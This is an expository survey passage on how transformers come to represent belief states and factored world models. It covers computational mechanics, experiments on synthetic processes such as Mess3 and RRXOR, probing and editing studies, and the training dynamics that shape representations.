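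A small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters when testing for linear representations. The model linearly encodes whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes for this feature reached 99% accuracy. Earlier linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, which had seemed to be evidence against a linear representation.

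The proofs by Park, Jiang and their colleagues concern the final layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The exact solution by Yang and colleagues covers hidden layers, but it predicts that alignment keeps improving with depth if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. Nobody has yet explained why linear features in language models are so often clearest in the middle layers.

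## What must a model represent to predict its data optimally?

The theories of latent concepts can't yield a vector for English text, because nobody knows all the concepts behind it or their probabilities. Researchers can write a program that generates artificial text, and then work out what a perfect predictor of that text would have to keep track of after each token. They can then train a transformer on the same text and look for that information in the residual stream.

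The theory behind the calculation is computational mechanics, which physicists developed in the late 1980s to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proved its main results. The theory groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and each group is called a causal state. A predictor that knows only the current causal state does as well as one that remembers the entire past. Any other summary that predicts equally well needs more memory. An optimal predictor therefore has to preserve every difference between pasts that affects the future, however distant, and can forget everything else. The proofs assume that the statistics of the sequence stay the same over time.

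### A process small enough to solve by hand

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token with each move. Each token x has a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

Shai and colleagues use the example of the Zero-One-Random process, which repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, as in 010011011. It has three states, 0, 1 and R, named after the token that comes next. The only nonzero entries of T(0) are 1 for the move from state 0 to state 1 and ½ for the move from R to state 0. Those of T(1) are 1 for the move from state 1 to R and ½ for the move from R to state 0.

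Suppose a reader knows these rules but starts at an unknown point in the sequence. The reader's belief state η is a row of three numbers, the probabilities of the three hidden states. After each new token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the numbers in the numerator. This sum is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

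The reader starts with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first token is a 0, the process may have been in state 0 and moved to state 1, or it may have been in R and moved to state 0. The first path has a joint probability with the token of ⅓ × 1 = ⅓, and the second has ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. Dividing the numerator, (⅙, ⅓, 0), by its sum, ½, gives the new belief state (⅓, ⅔, 0). If the next token is a 1, it must have come from state 1, because state 0 never emits a 1. The process must now be in R, so the belief state is (0, 0, 1).

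| Text so far | Belief in states 0, 1 and R | Probability that the next token is 1 | Probability that the token after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 0 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, after "10" and after "01". A model that kept only its next-token prediction would treat these three situations as the same. But after "01" the token after next is always a 0, and after "10" it is a 1 three times out of four. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe causal states through a similar refinement. It groups pasts by their predictions for the next token, then splits the groups by their predictions for the next two tokens, then three, and so on.

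This process has seven belief states, the first four in the table and the three in which the reader is certain. The reader knows the hidden state after at most three tokens. The belief states and the transitions between them form another hidden Markov model, called the mixed-state presentation. It describes how an ideal reader's knowledge changes as the original model generates text.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about which state the process is in, and the centre represents complete ignorance. In general, n hidden states give a shape with n − 1 dimensions, called a simplex. Shai and colleagues proposed that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would arrange its representations as the belief states are arranged in the simplex.

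### The Mess3 fractal

Their main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the hidden state has a 90% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of changing to each of the other two. The process then emits the token that matches the new state 85% of the time, and each of the other tokens 7.5% of the time.

The reader of this text is never certain. After one A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After "AB" it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and after "BA" about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), because the more recent token has more weight. Each new token maps the whole set of belief states to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner of the triangle. These copies contain further copies, so the full set is a fractal. A match with a pattern this intricate is much less likely to be a coincidence than a match with a few clusters.

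Shai and colleagues found this fractal in a plane of a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. The transformer had four layers and trained for a million steps on sequences of ten tokens. The match improved as the model's predictions got better, so it came from training and not from the architecture. When the researchers fitted the regression on a random 20% of the inputs, the other 80% still formed the fractal, with a similar error.

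Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training. The error in reading belief states from the vectors kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of training steps, and so did the gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss. But in one network trained for 100 million steps, the error in reading belief states started to rise again after about 50 million steps and then began to level off. A finite transformer can't compute these belief states exactly, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may lead to a slightly different arrangement. If so, the theory closely approximates what the network learns, but doesn't describe its final state.

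### Information about later tokens

Experiments on Mess3 can't show that a model represents more than its next-token prediction, because the three beliefs and the probabilities of A, B and C are linear functions of each other. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can therefore distinguish a representation of the beliefs from one of the probabilities.

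Shai and colleagues therefore also used the Random-Random-XOR process, or RRXOR. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. No two tokens are correlated, and structure appears only in groups of three or more. PMI would be zero for every pair, so a theory based on co-occurrence would predict no structure.

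The researchers measured the distance between the transformer's representations of each pair of belief states. These distances matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The model had evidently kept distinctions between belief states that did not affect next-token predictions.

But no single layer contained the whole RRXOR geometry. It appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers into one. The longer vector gives the regression more numbers to fit with, so this match is weaker evidence than a match in a single layer. Shai and colleagues explain that the final layer only has to produce the next-token prediction, so the model can discard other information before that point. They cite earlier work on language models in which information about distant tokens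 was easiest to read in intermediate layers. Such discarding may be part of the reason linear features tend to be clearest there.

A recurrent network must keep this information to predict optimally, because it reads a text one token at a time and carries everything it retains in a single state. If that state lacks some information about the past, the network can't recover it, so Shalizi and Crutchfield's results apply directly. It is not obvious why a transformer should keep the information, since it can access earlier positions directly. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is much less clear for transformers, and treat it as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

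### Why a linear probe can read beliefs

The probability of any future sequence x₁x₂…xₙ is a linear function of the belief state:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ | past) = η T(x₁) T(x₂) ⋯ T(xₙ) **1**

For a given future, the factors to the right of η multiply to a fixed column of weights, one for each state. In the Zero-One-Random process, the weights for the token after next being a 1 are 1, ½ and 0. After "10", the belief state (½, ½, 0) gives a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, as in the table. If a belief state is a mixture of two others, its predictions are the same mixture of their predictions. Distances and directions in the simplex are therefore meaningful, and nearby belief states give similar predictions.

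*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which examines a model trained on poker games, uses the same fact to justify linear probes. If the residual stream holds the belief state, a linear probe should be able to read predictions from it. This assumes that the belief state is stored linearly, but a network could store the same beliefs in a nonlinear code and decode them when necessary. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly, although its vectors do not encode the belief states linearly. The theory of optimal prediction determines what information a model needs, but not how the model encodes it. The evidence that gradient descent finds a linear code comes from experiments.

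The output layer even creates some pressure towards a different code. A transformer's final scores are linear in the residual stream and correspond to the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Unlike the probabilities themselves, these logarithms are not linear in the beliefs. Liu and colleagues, whose theory of latent concepts covers the final layer, accordingly derive log-probabilities of concepts. The two accounts are compatible if a model first computes its beliefs and then converts them into logarithms, as Balcells and colleagues suggest.

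### Does the model use the fractal?

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether editing the fractal changes the predictions of the original Mess3 network. They used a probe to move the network's vector from one belief state to another and compared the resulting prediction with the correct one for the new belief.

The result depended on the method used to fit the probe. Ordinary regression minimises only the error in reading the beliefs. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength λ on large weights. A third method ignores how well the beliefs can be read and searches for the directions in which edits have the correct effect.

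| How the directions were found | Error in reading beliefs | Error of predictions after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for effective edits | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression reproduced the fractal almost perfectly, but edits based on it had practically no effect on the output. The mathematics explains why. Along each principal component of the vectors, the weight of the probe is

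weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. With no penalty, λ is zero, and a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight even if its link with the target is very slight. In the Mess3 network, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had more than 90% of the probe's squared weight. The penalty keeps the denominator from getting so small.

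Testing the probe on sequences left out of the fitting would not have revealed the problem, because ordinary regression still estimated the beliefs about ten times as accurately as ridge regression there. The same failure occurred in Llama-2-7B. Edits along a probe for people's birth years fitted by ordinary regression were no better than no edit, while edits along a ridge probe roughly halved the error.

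Edits along the ridge probe's directions changed the Mess3 network's predictions mostly as the theory requires, so the network uses something close to the belief geometry. But the triangle in those directions is visibly distorted. Some distortion is expected so near the output, where the network needs log-probabilities. The perfect fractal therefore shows what an outside observer can calculate from the network's vectors, while the network's output depends on a rougher version of it.

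In Mess3, beliefs and next-token predictions are equivalent, so even a successful edit shows only that the network uses its next-token prediction. A stronger test would change a belief without changing the next-token prediction, then check whether the network's later predictions change.

### How attention bends the geometry

Bayesian updating goes one token at a time, because the effect of each token depends on the beliefs held before it. An attention layer instead computes a contribution from each earlier token separately, in parallel, and adds them up. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked what the best approximation to Bayesian updating is under this restriction, and whether transformers learn it.

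Let π be the reader's belief before seeing any text. The constrained belief at position d is

π + Σ [ P(state at d | token at s) − π ],

where the sum covers all positions s up to d. Each term is the change in belief that one token would cause if it were the only token the reader had seen. The older the token, the smaller its effect, because the hidden state may have changed in the meantime. In Mess3, where x is the probability of changing to each of the other states, the effect of a token n places back shrinks by a factor of (1 − 3x)ⁿ.

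In one version of Mess3, x is 0.15 and the matching token appears 60% of the time. A single A then raises the belief in its state from 0.33 to 0.60, an increase of 0.27. One step later, that increase has shrunk to 0.27 × 0.55, or about 0.15. After "AA", the constrained belief is 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.15 = 0.75, which is close to the exact value of 0.73. But the error grows over a long run of As, with the constrained belief approaching 0.93 and the exact belief only 0.82, because an ideal reader who already expects an A learns less from seeing one. In other versions of Mess3, the constrained belief can exceed one.

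The researchers trained single-layer transformers on several versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream between attention and the feedforward network. The vectors formed a fractal that differed from the belief states and resembled the constrained beliefs. The attention weights also declined with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The feedforward network then stretched and compressed the fractal into the true belief geometry. Here, the researchers found the patterns with principal component analysis, so they did not fit the vectors to the expected shape.

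The theory also predicts how many attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) a layer needs. When x is above ⅓, 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the hidden state changes at every step, so an A is evidence for its state now, against it one step later, and for it again after two steps. One head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Two heads can produce it if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one handles even distances while the other handles odd ones. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well, while networks with two heads learned the predicted solution.

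This goes further than Shai and colleagues' original prediction because it covers the steps of the computation as well as its result, but it has gaps. The constrained beliefs match the intermediate vectors best when the matching token appears between 20% and 60% of the time. The embeddings at the first two positions point opposite to the predicted direction, and the researchers do not know why. They also have no formula for what the feedforward network does. Mess3 is an unusually easy case for attention, because how long a token matters depends only on its distance. In English, the word "not" may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the words around it.

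### Processes with no finite hidden Markov model

Some processes can be predicted from a few numbers, even though a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to represent them. One is the Bloch Walk, which Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) designed as a test in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. A point (u, v) inside a circle of radius one summarises everything the past reveals about the future. In their version, the tokens 0 and 1 have probabilities of about 0.25 + 0.069v and 0.25 − 0.069v, and the tokens 2 and 3 have probabilities of about 0.25 + 0.069u and 0.25 − 0.069u. The point starts at the centre. Seeing a 0 moves it to v = 0.27, and a second 0 moves it to v = 0.51.

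The update has the same form as for belief states, but some entries of the matrices are negative, so they can't be the probabilities of moving between hidden states. Such a process is called a generalised hidden Markov model, and the only requirement is that no sequence of tokens has a negative probability. A predictor then has to track a predictive vector instead of a list of probabilities.

The circle is a slice through the possible states of a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. A second example, the Moon process, has no finite quantum description either, but it has a three-dimensional generalised one. The networks themselves are classical, and they can store a point in a circle because their vectors contain continuous numbers, whereas a finite hidden Markov model has a limited list of states.

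Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on these processes. They fitted a linear map from each network's vectors to the predictive vectors and compared the angles between pairs of points. For the transformers and one of the recurrent designs, R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. When they repeated this with the belief states of an ordinary Markov model that uses only the last three tokens, R² was between 0.36 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and the Moon process. Untrained networks did not contain the predicted geometry.

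The experiments show that a network's vectors match the compact description even when it isn't a set of beliefs about hidden states. They are weaker evidence that networks use this description rather than any alternative. The Markov model with three tokens of memory is a crude comparison, and many of its belief states are identical or at right angles. In the Bloch Walk, u and v also follow directly from the next-token probabilities, so any accurate predictor has to contain them in some form. The networks also matched the geometry of another process, FRDN, whose predictive vector can't be worked out from the next-token probabilities. But FRDN has only two tokens and resets whenever a particular one of them appears, so texts of up to eight tokens produce at most 16 different predictive vectors.

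### From artificial processes to English

In one sense, the theory covers all text, because every probability distribution over sequences of tokens has a hidden Markov model if the number of hidden states may be infinite. Text with matching brackets, for example, needs infinitely many states to track how many brackets are open. But because such a model always exists, knowing that it exists doesn't help us predict anything about a particular text. Researchers could make sharp predictions for Mess3 because they knew its matrices. Nobody knows the matrices for English, and even if someone did, calculating the belief states would be infeasible with many hidden states and long texts.

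Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same text, and their belief states look different. A network trained only on the text can't learn which one the researchers used. In *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, Riechers and Elliott (2025) show how to convert any two such models, including quantum ones, into a standard generalised form that reveals whether they produce the same text. The smallest description is unique up to a linear transformation. The data therefore determine how many dimensions the geometry has and which points share a line or plane, but not the distances and angles. The theories of linear concepts have the same limitation. In these experiments, the distances and angles come from a fitted linear map.

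The grouping of pasts into causal states doesn't depend on the choice of generator, and it gives a qualitative prediction even for English. If two texts imply different probabilities for what follows, an optimal model must represent them differently. In Othello, the board position determines which moves are possible from then on, so the belief state is the position. This may explain why the Othello transformer encodes the board. But an optimal model need not give identical vectors to two texts with the same future, and real models are not optimal.

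Researchers can also test large language models on a process with known matrices by putting its output in the prompt. Balcells and colleagues gave six open models long sequences of the letters F, Q and V from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed most of these processes themselves so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear probes read the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the vectors contained more information about the beliefs than the next-token probabilities or their logarithms could explain. When the researchers replaced the belief in one of the later layers, the model's prediction changed to fit the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

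These models had learned from ordinary text, so the result does not depend on training a small network on a single process. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. They also leave open whether the extra information about beliefs affects predictions beyond the next token. Some of the high scores may be weaker evidence of beliefs than they appear, because in three of the four families, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each token depended on at most the previous one.

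The size of the belief state is another obstacle for natural text. Shai and colleagues argue that a model with the lowest possible loss needs about as many dimensions in its residual stream as the smallest generator of the data has states. That number doubles with every independent yes-or-no fact that affects the text, so for English it would far exceed the size of any residual stream. A language model must therefore compress its beliefs, and the theory of optimal prediction does not determine which parts it should drop. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models use fewer dimensions by tracking independent parts of the world separately.

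## How does a model represent a world made of many parts?

To predict a detective story well, a reader has to keep track of several things, such as who has the key, which room the butler is in and whether it is morning, afternoon or night. Three such questions with three possible answers each give 27 possible situations, and a full belief state assigns a probability to each situation. Since the probabilities add up to one, the belief state has 26 dimensions, or 3^N − 1 for N questions. A reader who keeps a separate belief about each question needs only two numbers per question, or 2N in total.

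| Three-state parts | Dimensions for joint beliefs | Dimensions for separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
| 20 | About 3.5 billion | 40 |

Without superposition, the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream can represent joint beliefs about up to seven three-state parts, or separate beliefs about up to 1,152. The factored world hypothesis of Shai and colleagues is that transformers tend to represent beliefs about each part separately, in subspaces orthogonal to one another.

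### When separate beliefs lose nothing

Separate beliefs about each part of the world leave out correlations between the parts. Suppose the reader thinks each of two hidden switches is on with probability ½. If the switches are unrelated, each of the four combinations has probability ¼. If they always match, "both on" and "both off" each have probability ½. The separate beliefs are the same in both cases, but learning the state of one switch reveals the other only if they always match.

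The separate encoding loses nothing if the joint probabilities are always products of the separate ones. Shai and colleagues prove that beliefs keep this product form if they start in it and the parts are conditionally independent given the tokens. This means that the matrix for every token x is a Kronecker product, with one factor for each part:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

Bayes' rule then splits into N smaller updates, one for each part n:

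η_n' = η_n T_n(x) / (η_n T_n(x)**1**)

The parts can still influence each other, as long as the influence passes through the tokens. For example, one speaker's mood in a transcript can depend on the other's last remark, because the reader has also seen that remark.

Noise breaks the condition. Suppose each token reports the state of both switches, but half the time a random choice from the four possible reports replaces the true one. A reader with no earlier information sees the report "both on" and arrives at these probabilities:

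| | Second switch on | Second switch off |
|---|---|---|
| First switch on | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| First switch off | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each switch is on with probability 0.75, so treating the beliefs about them as independent would give a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, that both are on, which is too low. The switches themselves are unrelated, but the reader's beliefs about them are now linked. If the first switch turns out to be on, the report was probably genuine, and the probability that the second is on rises to 0.83. If the first is off, the report was false, and that probability falls to 0.5.

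### Five processes behind 432 tokens

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the combined output of five independent hidden processes, three versions of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. At each step, every Mess3 process emits one of three symbols and every Bloch Walk emits one of four. A single token encodes all five symbols, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The tokens were plain integers, so the input didn't show that tokens 0 and 1, for example, differ in only one of the five symbols.

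Each process's predictive vector varies in two dimensions, so the theory predicts 10 dimensions for a factored representation and 242 for a joint one. Both would contain the same information because the processes are independent. However, the product-form beliefs lie on a curved surface that spans all 242 dimensions in the joint representation, while in the factored one they lie in a flat 10-dimensional space.

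To see which geometry the network had learned, the researchers counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance in the residual stream. A factored representation would need 10 components and a joint one would need 135. The network's count was about 100 before training and about 11 afterwards. Its residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but a network with 480 dimensions, which had room for it, also factored its beliefs.

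The researchers then varied the symbols of one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. The components needed for the five processes added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the data together, so the subspaces shared few directions. During training, the two main directions for each process also became closer to perpendicular to those for the other processes. The separation began in the token embeddings, which varied in about 12 directions, the number needed to specify three symbols with three possible values each and two with four.

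In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, and each one's behaviour depended on the symbols emitted by those before it. This dependence passes through the tokens, so a separate belief about each process is still enough, and the network again used about 10 dimensions.

Like the earlier tests on Mess3 and the Bloch Walk, these experiments can't show whether a network keeps more than the next token requires. The network may also have reasons for factoring other than saving dimensions. The logarithm of a token's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its five symbols' probabilities, so the output layer can calculate its scores by adding five separate contributions. A factored representation suits that calculation however many dimensions the network has.

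### Factoring first, correlations later

Shai and colleagues next replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones. This kind of noise links beliefs about unrelated switches, so keeping those beliefs separate makes the predictions worse. At every noise level, the network still compressed its representations to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. At high noise levels, the representations then slowly expanded into more dimensions as the predictions improved. With up to 5% noise, the final representation differed only slightly from the one learned without noise.

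The researchers conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training tends to find factored solutions even when others would predict better. A simpler explanation may be that the network learns the correlations last because they improve its predictions least, which would produce the same two stages. Separate beliefs capture most of what is predictable in this data, and word2vec-like models also learn the strongest patterns first.

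Recurrent networks also tend toward the factored representation, but less sharply than transformers. In a simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions, 10 components accounted for 95% of the variance, while in one with 64 dimensions it took about 16. LSTMs, which have a more elaborate memory, spread their variance over extra components even at 32 dimensions. Linear maps recovered all five beliefs from every network. A simple recurrent network with 256 dimensions had enough room for the joint representation, but its representation was still much closer to the factored one.

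### Beliefs about interacting agents

The parts of a story are often people who respond to each other. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that interact in this way. Each agent is a transducer, a small probabilistic machine that receives a symbol, updates a hidden state and emits a symbol in response. Two agents form a loop when each one's output is the other's input.

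They prove that any pair of symbol streams can be described as two agents in a loop. If x and y are the symbols in the two streams, the probability of each step splits into two factors:

p(xₜ, yₜ | past) = p(yₜ | past) × p(xₜ | yₜ, past)

The first factor is a rule for one agent and the second is a rule for the other. Any two streams can be factored this way, so the factorization is not evidence that two agents produced them. The description is useful when each agent needs only a few hidden states.

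An observer who sees every symbol the agents exchange can keep separate beliefs about them without losing information. The belief about one agent must also cover an action that the agent has chosen but the observer has not yet seen. In the main experiment, one agent had three hidden states and the other had two states and two possible actions. A joint belief about both agents would take 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 dimensions, while separate beliefs take 2 + 3 = 5.

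Ehrlich and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this loop. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent from the transformer's last layer with an R² of at least 0.992. This score is less impressive given that probes on an untrained network also reached at least 0.83 when the researchers swapped the agents' roles. The sequences were only eight steps long, so even random weights probably preserve much of the information a probe needs. Training still reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

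Interventions provide better evidence. The researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with one from another sequence, left its belief about the other agent alone, and calculated what an ideal observer with this mixture of beliefs would predict. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and this target. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions, as the theory requires. The researchers had to fit a map from beliefs to vectors instead of inverting a probe, because their probes had the same weakness in low-variance directions that Emneby and colleagues describe.

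The edits came after the last layer, where only the output calculation remains. They show that the output depends on each belief separately, but not that the network uses the edited belief to interpret later tokens.

Editing also worked less well on some loops. When one agent was a two-state process called the simple nonunifilar source, edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three of four cases, but widened it by 41% in the fourth. The fourth edit failed partly because it also changed the other agent's belief, but even after preventing that change, it closed only 14% of the gap. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why these loops behave differently.

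Separate beliefs take fewer dimensions to represent than joint beliefs, and the difference grows with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone" where each agent passes symbols to the next, five agents would require up to 59,048 dimensions for joint beliefs and 40 for separate ones. The actual beliefs fill only part of these spaces. With three to five agents, the number of components in the trained networks was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs, while joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

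### Hiding one side of the conversation

Removing symbols from the text, which Ehrlich and colleagues call coarse-graining, can make the text harder to represent. If an observer sees only one agent's actions, the other's hidden actions could have affected both agents, so the observer's beliefs about the two become correlated. Ehrlich and colleagues built a loop in which an ideal observer's beliefs need 8 components when both agents' actions are visible and about 22 when either agent's actions are hidden.

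Networks were trained on each of five randomly drawn versions of this loop. Capturing 95% of the variance took 16 components on average for networks that saw everything, and 27 or 28 for those that saw only one agent. The number was higher for the partial view in all ten comparisons, although in one case by only two components. It did not differ consistently at 80% of the variance, so the additional dimensions account for little of the activity.

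Written text leaves out a lot, such as most of what a novel's characters do and the private messages behind a forum thread. A model of such text may therefore lose information by keeping its beliefs about different people entirely separate.

Andreas argued in 2022 that predicting the next token leads language models to represent the agents behind a text. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that linear probes could read both a story character's beliefs and those of an all-knowing observer from a model's attention heads. The theory of optimal prediction would suggest this, since representing what a con artist knows and wants, and what the victim believes, helps a model predict the con artist's next line.

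A model can represent a character's aims without having those aims. If a probe detects an intention to deceive while the model processes a dialogue, the intention may belong to a character in the dialogue rather than to the model. The experiments with transducers do not address whether training can also give the model such aims, because the agents in those experiments have hidden states but no goals.

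### Searching a pretrained model

None of the networks in these experiments learned from human text. Balcells and colleagues found belief states in large language models, but each of their prompts came from a single process, and they leave processes with several parts to future work.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief states about ordinary language in Gemma-2-9B, without deciding in advance what they should be about. An algorithm sorted the 16,384 feature directions of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 into groups that each spanned a small subspace. A second network then tested whether each group's activity on web text filled a simplex, such as a triangle, whose corners might stand for hidden states. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, the method found a separate group for each process, but how well the groups matched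 the true beliefs varied widely, with R² from 0.31 to 0.89. In Gemma, it found 13 candidate simplices with three or four corners.

A triangle can appear without any belief state, because three features that are active in three different kinds of context form three corners even if the model never represents a mixture. Levinson therefore tested whether a position inside the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of those passed in both.

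To check for false positives, Levinson also sorted the features into random groups of the same sizes. Only three random groups looked enough like a simplex to reach the prediction test, compared with 13 real groups, which suggests that the real groups have more structure. Five of the real groups passed the test and none of the random groups did, but this is weak evidence. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall among the real groups about 29% of the time.

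The intervention test pushed the model's vectors towards one corner, then used another language model to judge whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description. Four of the five candidates that had passed the prediction test could not be tested this way, because their corners had no description that the second model could reliably recognise. The eight candidates that were tested scored between 0.12 and 0.42, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36.

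Only one candidate both passed the prediction test and scored above every random group. Its three corners seem to correspond to grammatical person: "he" or "they", "I", and "you". Edits between the first two worked best, but the second model could hardly detect the "you" corner even in unedited text. The candidate also failed the prediction test in the interior of the triangle, where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most, so it may represent grammatical person but not uncertainty about it.

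### Planting a hidden variable

A search like Levinson's is hard to check because nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, solved this by generating text with a known hidden state. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its residual stream along one of eight unrelated feature directions at each token. The active direction was the hidden state, and at each token it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea could calculate Gemma's token probabilities under each direction, and therefore an ideal reader's exact beliefs for comparison.

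A 110-million-parameter transformer then learned from these documents alone. A probe recovered the ideal reader's beliefs from the transformer with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven states instead of to a neighbour, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current state, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the first network had learned the ring. In the part of each document before the first jump, where the ring structure hardly helps, the two networks scored the same.

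The average vectors for the eight states also contained a ring in the correct order. The ring accounted for 38% of the variance between the states, though it was not visible in the top two principal components. The true order fitted better than all 2,519 other possible orders, but it did not stand out in the control network. Jerpelea had chosen unrelated directions, so the ring must have come from how the hidden state moved. But a reader who knows the ring always gives some probability to neighbouring states, so the averages may partly reflect beliefs about the current state rather than a fixed arrangement of the eight concepts. Jerpelea did not edit the vectors to test whether the network uses the ring.

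## What besides the data shapes the representation?

In Jerpelea's experiment, the ring of hidden states could only have come from the text. Other features of a representation may depend on choices the developer makes separately from the text, such as the network's size and architecture, the length of training and the order of the training examples. Each training run can also start from different random weights, even when all of these are fixed. The more these influences matter, the less anyone can predict from the training data alone.

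### Simple statistics come first

Networks tend to learn short, common patterns before long, rare ones. In 2024, Cagnetta and Wyart explained part of this order with an artificial grammar that generates sentences as trees. Hidden variables higher in the tree create correlations between tokens that are further apart. These correlations are weaker, so a model needs more text to distinguish them from chance. As its training set grows, the model can recover higher levels of the tree.

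Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested a similar idea by randomly assigning otherwise identical facts in a synthetic language to shallower or deeper statistical evidence. Deeper evidence delayed early learning more than fourfold, and the delay was substantial in every architecture tested. Chang and Bergen (2022) found that real language models' predictions first resemble word frequencies, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, and only later reflect the wider context. Choshen and colleagues (2022) reported that the order of learning is consistent across architectures and starting weights. The data therefore seems to determine much of this order, but how far a model gets through it depends on how long it trains.

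Longer training can also remove structure. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, contexts get similar vectors because they share possible next tokens. But almost every long context occurs only once in a corpus, so it has only one recorded next token. For such data, the theory of neural collapse predicts that long training gives identical vectors to contexts with the same next token and places contexts with different next tokens equally far apart, whatever the contexts mean.

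Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on 800 inputs, each made up of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant such as "small circle". The correct answer for that example is the single token "red circle", one of eight answers formed from two colours and four shapes. Neural collapse predicts a cosine similarity of −1/7 between the vectors for any two different answers, so the vector for "red circle" should be no closer to the vector for "red square" than to the one for "blue star".

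Early in training, the vectors instead reflected how many attributes the inputs shared, and in some models the correlation with this semantic pattern was close to 1. After 10,000 passes through the data, the pattern had weakened and the vectors were closer to equally separated. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so the semantic stage was not caused by limited capacity. Two more complex artificial languages also produced an early semantic stage, although in one of them the narrower networks kept more of the structure.

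A possible explanation comes from a simplified model that adds up the vectors of the input words. In the first step of training, the vectors for "dark red" and "light red" both move roughly towards the average output vector of the four red answers, so inputs of the same colour become similar even though the loss doesn't reward this. The model also rescales each sum to length one, which means the lowest possible loss requires equal separation, and further training removes the similarity. Without the rescaling, the semantic arrangement lasts.

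These experiments used thousands of passes through the same data. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never leave the semantic stage, but Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested training on fresh data.

### What attention does on average

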